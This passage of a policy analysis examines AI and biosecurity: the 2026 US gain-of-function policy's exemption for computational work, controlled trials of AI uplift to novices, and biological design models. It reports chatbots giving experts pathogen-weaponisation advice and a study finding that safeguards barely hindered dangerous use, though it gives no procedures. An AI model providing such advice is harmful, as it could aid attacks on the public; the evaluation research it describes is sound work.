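The policy most clearly covers a team that asks NIH for money to make a virus designed by an AI model. If making the virus would meet the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, the policy applies even though the design came from a computer. NIH cannot fund a team that sets out to produce one of the seven outcomes when grave consequences are possible. If such an outcome is a real possibility but not the goal, the proposal goes through the full chain of review.

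Many AI-designed organisms would need no such review. *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) discusses a *Science* study that used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. Such a virus counts as a biological agent under the policy, because the definition includes anything that can kill a living organism. But if the virus infects only harmless laboratory bacteria, it seems unlikely to have grave consequences for society, so the project would fall outside both gain-of-function categories.

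Unfamiliar designs are hard to judge. Experts usually predict how an altered virus will behave by comparing it with known relatives. For a design with no close relative, the main evidence may be the model's own prediction, which could overstate or understate the danger. A team might honestly report that a dangerous outcome was highly unlikely when it had no good way to estimate the odds. The policy requires the team to stop if the laboratory work then shows otherwise, but the organism would already exist by then.

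Scientists could also divide the work between two grants, one for designing the virus and one for making it. Only the second would need review by the third-party body, and by then the design might already be public.

#### A company pays for its own study

Finally, suppose a company uses private money to modify a virus in its own laboratory. If it receives no federal life-sciences funding, the government only "strongly" encourages it to arrange equivalent oversight. Failing to do so may hurt the company's eligibility for future federal grants and contracts, but this matters only if the company wants them.

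If the same company has a federal grant for another biological project, it counts as a funded research institution. It must look for dangerous work across all its life-sciences research and report any privately funded gain-of-function projects to its main federal funder once a year. It still does not have to stop them, because the prohibition applies to federal money. The US government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would need further legislation, and the executive order provides for an interagency group to explore the options.

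If the company's study is purely computational, it involves no biological agent, so the company probably has nothing to report. This is an important gap for AI because the largest AI companies can pay for their own research without biology grants.

### The missing guidance

Agencies could settle several of these questions in guidance. The policy gave them 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the review body, and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions and publish the list of entities of concern. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and name the responsible official.

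By early December 2026 the first two deadlines had passed with no public sign of the review body, agency guidance or list of entities. The agencies may still have met them, because the government has to publish the list only "as appropriate" and the policy does not require a public launch of the review body. Another passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days, rather than 120, to produce implementation guidance, so an agency that had published nothing by November could argue that it had until January.

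The delay matters to scientists whose work is on hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, used the 120-day limit and kept all projects already flagged as potentially dangerous paused until NIH had its own requirements in place. Guidance had still not appeared by 28 September, when the CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance, explained the policy in a webinar, *Understanding the New USG Policy for High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

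It is therefore unclear how the agencies will apply the policy to AI. NIH's July notice does not mention AI or computational research. In August NIH (2026) proposed a separate biosafety policy that would extend its laboratory rules from genetically engineered material to a wider range of biohazards, including unmodified germs that cause human disease. The draft covers research "in laboratory settings", so it would not apply to a project carried out entirely on a computer.

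The policy also commits OSTP to convening an interagency group to monitor developments where biology meets AI, including in silico research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported this when the policy came out. By early December there was no public record that the group had met. The policy sets no date for a first meeting and does not require the group to publish findings or propose rules. OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years and consider new technology when it does, but AI can change a great deal between reviews.

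### Britain and the World Health Organization

Other frameworks take a broader view of misuse but have less force. In Britain, the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, and two research councils that are now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, issued a joint statement on the risks of research misuse. Grant applicants must consider whether others could misuse their research, and the funders' reviewers and committees look for the same risk. The statement does not prohibit any category of research and relies on scientists and institutions to recognise and manage risks.

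The WHO published its global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences in September 2022. It covers laboratory accidents, theft and the misuse of knowledge, and assigns responsibilities to governments, funders, institutions, publishers and individual scientists. It lists AI among the fields whose overlap with biology is changing the risks. Governments are not required to use the framework and can adapt it to their own circumstances.

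Under the British statement, the university's scientists should consider misuse of their biological model when they apply for the grant, and a reviewer could object if they had not. Under the WHO framework, the university and the publisher would share responsibility for thinking about the release. Both approaches apply even if nobody handled an organism, but neither guarantees that someone with the right expertise examines the model. A scientist who sees no problem may face no further check. The American policy has much stronger penalties, but they mostly do not apply to this case.

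### The argument over the exemption

The computational exemption has attracted little detailed debate. Wain-Hobson writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky virology, and strongly supports the policy. Wain-Hobson does not object to the exemption. In Wain-Hobson's reading, the government will act when a design becomes an organism, and the promised interagency group shows that officials have noticed AI.

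His discussion of the bacterial viruses offers some support for waiting until that point. The researchers' model had 14,266 genomes from one group of viruses to learn from, and they concentrated on a single well-known virus. Wain-Hobson notes that still only 16 of the 285 designs they built were viable. He argues that far less data exists on the traits that would make a virus dangerous to people, so a computer's designs for those traits should be less reliable. If most designs fail, a design alone is weak evidence of danger.

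The same result can support the opposite view, because a 5.6% success rate still gave the researchers 16 working viruses. Wain-Hobson himself asks whether that was a success or a failure for AI. An exemption based on the weakness of current models would also need revisiting as the models improved. He also overstates the policy when he writes that it prohibits turning AI-assisted designs into real pathogens. It prohibits federal funding for designs that meet the gain-of-function definition, and some borderline projects can go ahead after review.

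Fleetwood makes the most direct criticism in a partisan newsletter article, *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*. He objects that taxpayers can still pay for the computer design of new biological agents, and the policy's text does allow this. His broader claim that the "potential" category lets the government fund experiments to make pathogens more harmful is weaker, because the review is meant to keep projects that meet the prohibited definition from being funded. However, the boundary between the categories is vague, so mistakes are possible.

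The scientists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose in *Nature* that dual-use policies reflect the risks from AI while recognising the benefits of genetically modifying viruses, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. They do not single out this exemption.

The merits of the exemption depend largely on which danger the policy is meant to prevent. If the main worry is a laboratory leak, which requires a physical organism, it makes sense to leave computer work alone and step in when someone proposes to build the design. The policy's central category, its rules for stopping experiments and its 24-hour reporting duty all fit that worry well.

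Deliberate misuse is different, because the person who makes the agent need not be the scientist who designed it. An attacker could use a published design or a released model and would never apply for a federal grant. The remaining checks would have to come from elsewhere, such as the suppliers of synthetic DNA. The US government recently imposed new ordering rules on those suppliers' customers, according to Homeland Security News Wire. DURC policy began with the worry about deliberate misuse, and the exemption leaves much of that worry unaddressed.

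Removing the exemption entirely would be a poor solution. Computational biology includes drug discovery, outbreak tracking and a vast amount of routine data analysis, and a review body that had to examine all of it would have little time for the few projects that mattered. A narrower rule could cover only models capable of directly enabling someone to design a dangerous agent. The 2024 policy encouraged oversight of these models but didn't require it. The government could have made that oversight compulsory in 2026, but it dropped the provision.

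## Does an AI summary or plan add danger if the facts are already public?

It can, but how much depends on which part of the work the user needs help with. In the studies published so far, AI helped beginners a lot with biology problems they could solve at a computer, but only a little, and perhaps not at all, with laboratory work. The laboratory result comes from mid-2025 models, and by early December 2026 nobody had published a comparable trial of a newer model.

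### The argument that public facts add nothing

A chatbot learns from text that people have already written, and it cannot run experiments to discover anything new. A user who asks it how a virus spreads could find the same facts with a search engine. On this view, the chatbot adds no danger, and refusing to answer only inconveniences students and doctors. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes this idea as the basis of early scepticism about AI and biological weapons.

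AI companies still use a version of the argument that repeating public facts adds no danger. In April 2026 the *New York Times* reported that chatbots had given biosecurity experts detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* quotes Alex Sanderford of Anthropic as saying there is "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act.

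The companies claim that the information is public and, separately, that information is not enough. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* makes a good case for the second claim. She argues that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been published for decades, and that biologists learn to carry them out through years of failing under a mentor. She accepts that AI has made the instructions faster and easier to find, but thinks this changes little if the hard part is the lab work.

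The claim that the information is public is weaker, because some people may not be able to find a public fact. A beginner who doesn't know the technical name for a problem can't search for the solution, and may not recognise it in a paper written for specialists. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, told Transformer that getting "all the information synthesized" in reply to a question is very different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

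### How an answer can help without a new fact

An AI system can bring together facts that nobody has considered together. In a classic, harmless example from 1986, Don Swanson linked research on fish oil and blood thickness with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that restricts blood flow to the fingers, although no publication directly connected fish oil with the syndrome. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) concludes from this that a new hypothesis can already be implicit in published papers and go unnoticed because nobody can read them all. A summary containing only public facts can therefore lead to a conclusion that is not public. Most summaries contain no such conclusion and only save the reader time.

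An AI system can also fit its advice to the user, which a textbook can't do. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested a chatbot for a company before its release and told the *Times* that it "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". But Relman named neither the company nor the pathogen, for fear of inspiring someone, so outsiders cannot check his account. His alarm is evidence that the chatbot's plan looked credible to an expert, but not that a beginner could carry it out.

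Once the work begins, the system can also help by correcting a user's mistakes, such as a misreading of an accurate paper, and by suggesting why an experiment failed. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes working out what went wrong and fixing it next time as an essential skill that textbooks alone cannot teach.

These reasons suggest that AI could help, but they do not show that it does. Chatbots can also mislead people. Joe Torres, who helped run the laboratory trial described below, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A beginner who follows such an answer may end up worse off than one who did not use a chatbot.

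### What a test has to compare

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance due to AI. To measure it, researchers need to compare people who have AI with similar people doing the same task with only the internet. A good plan written by a chatbot user is weak evidence of uplift on its own, since the same person might have written an equally good one after an afternoon of searching.

The debate started with a 2023 class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots took less than an hour to name candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest ways of getting them. The exercise had no control group. Controlled studies followed in 2024. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild improvement from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*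 (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) recounts all three studies. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old.

By 2025 much of the concern came from benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The best known in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about fixing laboratory problems. Test-takers must pick every correct statement from a list, which makes guessing hard. About three dozen expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, and the leading model in 2025 scored 43.8%. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times.

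When models did worse than experts on these tests, companies could cite the results to help rule out serious danger. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explains that this no longer works because models now beat experts on most of the tests. But specialists write the test questions, so a high score measures what the model knows without showing whether a beginner would ask the right question, believe the answer, or be able to do what it recommends.

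### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised controlled trial run for Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

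The participants attempted five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless, and the tasks did not form a single project. For each task, the researchers set a goal but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out the method and choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. The people who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

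The trial's main measure, chosen before it began, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The low numbers also limit what can be concluded from the trial. The researchers had planned for 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but few participants did. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

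The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It met the standard among people who attended nearly every session, but that was one of several comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for this. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

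The team combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect, and its lower end would mean that AI made success less likely. The model put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. The estimate is useful but deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the method after seeing the results. It would also be a mistake to multiply 1.4 by itself for each stage of a longer project, since the same model estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for completing the three core tasks together.

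The participants' own views of AI were less favorable. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier AI users did no better at growing cells. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, which suggests that many were not getting all the help available.

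Two of the trial's funders had a representative on its advisory board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, and a reassuring result suited the industry. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance and published their analysis code. The board, which also included specialists in virology and national security, assessed the ethical risks of publishing the results and authorised their release.

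### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged the common reading of the trial as proof that a lack of tacit knowledge was the real barrier. Their team from SecureBio and RAND read the participants' chats and notebooks for the DNA assembly task, the only one of the five in which the AI group did not have the higher success rate.

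Part of that task was desk work, because participants had to choose the right components and method before touching any equipment. Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered supplies, the original analysis counted 56 as having ordered the right ones, but many had ordered several components, including wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right components in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part is about 21% when measured against the 56 and 41% when measured against the 29.

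The higher figure may be an overestimate. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that those who chose wrongly might have failed anyway. Still, the reanalysis shows that some participants went wrong before they needed any practical skill, and that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The participants already had the information they needed to choose but lacked sound reasoning about it. A better model could have supplied that reasoning without revealing any new facts.

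Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and suggest that a new trial might find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but it will be untested until beginners use the newer models in a laboratory.

SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak also dispute how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the phrase covers skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They point to the 7,500 students, some still at high school, who enter a biological engineering competition each year. They think that only the expert judgment is a serious barrier and that the simplest forms of misuse don't require it.

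Olvera writes that even the basic skills are harder than they look, and that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to transfer a liquid accurately. The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet-only group managed to keep cells growing, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But so few people passed the opening exercise in measuring liquids that on the second day the organisers relaxed the requirement for moving on. The competition is also weaker evidence than it seems, because students usually have teachers and teammates, whereas the people in the trial worked alone.

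### The study of computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) involved no laboratory work. In the study, 57 novices attempted difficult problems from eight sets of test questions relevant to biosecurity. Some problems were multiple-choice, and others were long design or programming tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the most involved. People with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and check one against another, while the rest had only the ordinary internet.

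There were two groups of novices. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, using AI for some tasks and not for others, so that each person's results with and without AI could be compared. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with or without AI.

AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That number is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is still a large gain. Results varied a lot between tasks:

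| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A DNA design task on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| A virology design task, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

In the task in the last row, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that the problem was based on, and the advantage of AI disappeared. Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If they are right, much of what AI adds is the ability to find the relevant public source, which the sceptics assume people can already do. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

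The study also offers some evidence that AI helps by correcting mistakes. An automated analysis of the written answers found that correction of a major error was about 37 percentage points more common with AI, though the interval ran from 6 to 67 points. Participants, however, most often rated explanations and information retrieval as the most useful kinds of help, and only 12% chose error detection.

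On many of the tests, models working alone scored higher than novices using AI. In molecular biology, for example, the models scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. So the novices often failed to get, or to trust, answers the models could give. People may close some of this gap as they get used to working with AI, even if the models do not improve.

The study has several limitations. The written test results come from ten people, and the researchers alternated their conditions instead of assigning them at random. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort. A few participants found some of the test questions posted in full online. The comparison with experts overstates the novices' relative performance if they had longer to think, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

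Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards barely hinder dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because many of these participants may never have triggered the safeguards. A filter can classify a test question as ordinary coursework. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but nobody in the study did laboratory work. Elsewhere they call the effect in a physical laboratory "an urgent open question", which fits their results better.

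#### Why the researchers published

In a closing statement, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because people could learn from them that AI can stand in for scientific training. They published anyway, arguing that withholding the findings would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to design rules, training and access controls. They reported combined results and left out any detail that could serve as instructions.

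The danger of publishing was probably small by then. Newspapers were already covering the idea that chatbots might help with biological weapons, so one more report drew little extra attention to it. Publishing also gave policymakers a measured effect, with its uncertainty. Before that, they had mostly opinions and exam scores.

### Why both results can be right

Zhang's study found that AI more than tripled accuracy, while Hong's trial found no significant difference, though both used models from about the same time. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, because the studies measured different kinds of work. Participants in Zhang's study only had to produce a correct answer, whereas those in Hong's trial then had to carry it out with living cells and small amounts of liquid. Tacit knowledge matters much more in lab work of this kind.

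Time probably matters too. Each person in the laboratory trial had up to 156 hours and unlimited attempts, which gave them enough time to find a decent guide by ordinary searching. If AI mainly helps by finding and explaining things, then over eight weeks it should save people time more than it helps extra people succeed. The results for growing cells fit this explanation, but the trial did not test it.

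Mistakes can also do more damage in an experiment than in an exam, where a wrong answer loses one mark. A wrong choice early in an experiment can ruin everything that depends on it, and a beginner may not find out for days. A model that is usually right could therefore raise someone's test scores a lot and still leave them unable to finish a long procedure.

Better planning could still be harmful, and it would matter most to someone who already has the practical skills. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This is plausible, but the laboratory trial included only novices, and within that group it showed no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI. METR points out that trials with skilled teams would be harder to run, because experts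 are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

Automation could also make manual skill less important. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory checks in which a robot correctly assembled DNA using a program written by an OpenAI model. Someone with access to such a robot would need less hands-on practice, though they would still need the robot, the materials and a way to check the result.

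### Newer evaluations and untested models

Researchers have published several evaluations since the two studies collected their data, but none fills the gap in the laboratory evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. In the same month, two RAND scientists showed that commercially available models could assist with the hardest stage of making one human virus. Both results suggest that the models' advice has become more accurate, but they don't show how often a beginner could follow it successfully.

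A trial by the AI company Reflection shows how easily people can misread a weak test. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small study in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Some used Reflection's new model, Beam, and others used a competing model, Kimi K3. Reviewers checked each plan for 14 elements that a workable one should contain. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

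The study cannot support such a firm conclusion. Participants relied only on their assigned model, so the study compared two AI systems, not AI with the internet. Reflection mentions the small sample and an extreme result from one participant. These are reasons to be unsure whether there was an effect, not evidence that there was none. The company also acknowledges that the study had no laboratory component, and says its own laboratory trials, meant for more capable models, are at an early stage.

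Hong and colleagues write that researchers have barely studied whether high benchmark scores lead to better work in physical laboratories, citing sources that include the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most hands-on studies before their trial were short or had ten participants or fewer. The newest models in the trial were GPT-5, which participants received in the seventh of roughly eight weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1, which arrived four days before the end. No published randomised laboratory trial has tested Beam, Kimi K3 or any model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has released since then.

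METR's author thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money for these trials, since setting up Hong's took four people more than a year. That trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, but Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported in November 2026 that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's author proposes a new trial about every six months to test several models together and check whether the quicker benchmarks are still a useful guide.

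Even a clear result would not measure the risk of an attack, because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would infer if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They judged that this result would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak, a smaller increase than the fivefold gain in the laboratory.

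The proposal for regular trials also assumes that a company can act on a bad result. If people use a model through the company's own service, the company can strengthen the safeguards after a trial finds a problem. METR's author notes that this is not possible when a release can't be reversed, so the trial for those models would have to take place before release.

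## Is releasing a biological AI model like publishing dangerous research?

Releasing a biological AI model is like publishing dangerous research in one important way, because nobody can recall a model or a paper once other people have copies. But a paper reports particular results, which an editor can read before publication, while a model can produce results that its developers have never examined. Most of those results are untested predictions. A model can therefore be harder to review than a paper and less useful to someone who wants a design that works.

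### How a model learns from sequences

DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. To train a DNA model, developers have it predict the next letter in a stretch of natural DNA. Software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct letter slightly more likely, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, was trained on a collection of 8.8 trillion letters covering all domains of life, according to *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025).

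The model doesn't need labels describing what each gene does. Evolution tends to eliminate sequences that don't work, so the surviving ones contain patterns, and the model's predictions improve as it learns them. Protein models such as ESM3, from the start-up EvolutionaryScale, learn from chains of amino acids in a broadly similar way.

A trained DNA model can score a sequence by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each letter based on the letters before it. Suppose a gene has a G at a position where the model gives G a probability of 0.60 and T a probability of 0.01. Changing the G to a T makes the sequence about 60 times less likely, ignoring any effect on later letters. Researchers can treat such a drop as a sign that the change would damage the gene. The model can also write a new sequence by choosing one likely letter after another.

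Both the score and the new sequence reflect what natural DNA looks like. A high score does not mean that an enzyme works or that a virus spreads easily. To design for such a trait, developers generally also need data linking sequences to the trait, and those data are much scarcer than sequences alone.

### A model compared with a paper

A paper on a modified virus might describe five variants, and a reviewer can read about all five, but nobody can review everything a biological AI model could generate. A protein of only 100 amino acids, with 20 possibilities at each position, has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. Developers can only test the model on a sample of tasks, and they may miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

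In other ways, a paper gives its reader more than a model gives its user. Its authors have usually done the experiments, so the reader learns which variants worked. A model's user gets a list of candidates, and needs some expertise to know what to ask for and how to find out which candidates work. However, the Frontier Model Forum reports that general-purpose AI agents can already choose and operate some biological tools for the user.

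Releasing a biological AI model may be most like publishing a paper on a new laboratory technique, since both let people get results that the original researchers never considered. But a model also does much of the design work, which readers of a technique paper have to do themselves.

A model may also be released without any editor reviewing it. According to the National Academies, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said at the 2025 workshop on computational biology that developers can release a model before, during or after the publication of a paper, and that some "don't care about publications" and simply post their models online. When a journal does review a paper, the public may already have had the model for months.

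A US executive order issued in October 2023 required developers to tell the Department of Commerce about models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10^23 calculations. The requirement applied whether or not developers published in a journal. It did not cover models trained with fewer calculations, however dangerous. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

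When the NSABB reviewed the H5N1 papers, it could suggest cutting the methods and keeping the conclusions. Developers can't remove a specific ability from a finished model in the same way, because its abilities are spread across millions or billions of parameters. They can more easily limit what the model learns by leaving data out before training starts.

### Capabilities of concern

Since nobody can read through a model's possible outputs, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, propose judging models by what they enable people to do. In this 2025 paper they took the experimental outcomes that the 2024 American policy singled out and wrote down AI equivalents, which they call "capabilities of concern". A shortened version of Pannu and colleagues' list shows how closely the two match:

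| Outcome of an experiment | Corresponding AI capability |
|---|---|
| A pathogen spreads more easily | Designing or modelling greater transmissibility |
| A pathogen causes worse disease | Designing or modelling greater virulence |
| A toxin becomes more potent, or is new | Designing toxic molecules or proteins |
| A pathogen infects different hosts | Designing changes in host range |
| Drugs, vaccines or existing immunity stop working | Designing resistance to treatment or escape from immunity |
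| Standard tests miss the agent | Designing agents that are harder to detect |

Every row except the toxin one has a close counterpart in the 2004 Fink report. Biologists have broadly agreed for two decades on which results to worry about, and Pannu and colleagues think AI developers should use that work instead of starting again.

Their list also includes producing data that a model could learn from, which earlier lists did not emphasise. A laboratory might measure a trait in thousands of variants, none of them alarming, and the full dataset could still help someone train a model to design variants with that trait. Some of the same researchers have therefore proposed tiered access to pathogen data.

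Pannu and colleagues argue against judging models by lists of named pathogens. Such lists are easy to follow and still useful for controlling whole organisms, but they miss new designs. The American government has outcome-based criteria that would suit these models, but it does not apply them because its 2026 policy exempts computational work.

They would test first for abilities that could lead to a pandemic, because a virus can keep spreading while a toxin harms only the people it reaches. This is a sensible way to use scarce effort, but it means less scrutiny of smaller attacks that are easier to carry out.

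The capabilities are still described too generally to work as tests. Someone has to turn "designing greater transmissibility" into a scored task and decide which score is too high. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, have signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their models before release, but it does not define the dangerous abilities. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, nobody had published an independent biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures, and the published studies were mostly about chatbots.

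### What the models have done so far

A design that exists only on a computer is a much weaker result than one that works in a laboratory, and reports on AI and biology often fail to distinguish between the two.

Researchers have used AI to propose new chemicals that another model predicted would be toxic. Pannu and colleagues count this as computational exploration only. They consider just one of the capabilities they list, generating versions of a virus that escape immunity, to be fully achieved and scientifically validated. The study they cite for this is about forecasting viral escape from data collected before the COVID-19 pandemic. Vaccine designers also need to forecast escape, which shows how hard it can be to separate the dangerous ability from the useful one.

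*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a June 2026 article, notes that scientists have made working proteins in the laboratory that do not exist in nature. The most striking laboratory result comes from the study of AI-designed bacterial viruses that Wain-Hobson discussed, in which 16 of 285 designs worked. Several of the 16 were more infectious than the natural viruses used as templates, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025). The study showed that a model can write a complete, working viral genome. The June 2026 article reports that this raised concerns about similar work on viruses that could cause a pandemic.

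The same article makes the broader claim that models can increasingly predict which hosts a dangerous virus will infect and what its mutations will do. Scientists used to need animal experiments for this, as in the ferret studies of H5N1. If the predictions became accurate enough, a scientist could, without handling a virus, learn something close to what Fouchier and Kawaoka learned. The 2026 policy would not require anyone to review the project. How close the models are to that level of accuracy is disputed.

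### What remained out of reach in 2025

The most thorough public assessment is the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025). Its committee examined three tasks of increasing difficulty and reached a different conclusion on each.

- **Designing a toxin.** Existing tools could already do this, and DNA suppliers' screening might miss some of the results. The committee expected any harm to stay local, because toxins do not spread from person to person.
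- **Making an existing pathogen more virulent.** Tools might model a few specific features related to virulence, but the data were poor and the biology was too complicated for reliable predictions.
- **Designing a new virus from scratch.** No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no data that would be sufficient to train one.

The difference comes mostly from the available data. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out over decades. Scientists can also measure a protein's shape directly. But how easily a virus spreads depends on several of its genes, the host's body and how the two interact, so there is no single measurement to collect.

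Having many sequences does not solve this problem. By late 2024 a public database held more than 15 million coronavirus sequences, but according to the National Academies, scientists had measured properties such as escape from antibodies for only a small fraction of them. The committee also considered adeno-associated viruses, which cannot copy themselves and which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Even with unusually good data on which human cells these viruses enter, researchers who want to redirect one still have a model propose many varied designs, then narrow them down through repeated rounds of testing.

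The bacterial viruses appeared about six months later and made part of this assessment out of date. A model had helped produce new viruses that could copy themselves, which the committee had said was beyond any available tool. The committee's narrower conclusion, about agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, still looks sound because, as Wain-Hobson pointed out, data on dangerous traits are scarce.

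The committee expected its findings to become outdated and recommended an "if-then" strategy. The government would monitor new datasets for early signs of what models might soon do, and new abilities would trigger a fresh assessment. For example, if data clearly linking viral sequences to virulence became available, officials would check whether models could now design for virulence. Another trigger is a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one that can copy itself. One success in about 18 attempts is not very predictable, but it is close enough to show why such triggers need numerical thresholds, which the committee left for the government to set.

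### Does an untested design matter?

Many biologists object that a biological design may not function as a model predicts. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* says that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design to know whether it has practical value. Viruses are particularly sensitive to changes. Many, including influenza and the coronaviruses, store their genes as RNA, and the National Academies note that most changes to such a virus are likely to affect how well it functions. Their committee compared viral evolution to the weather, where a tiny difference at the start can make the outcome unpredictable.

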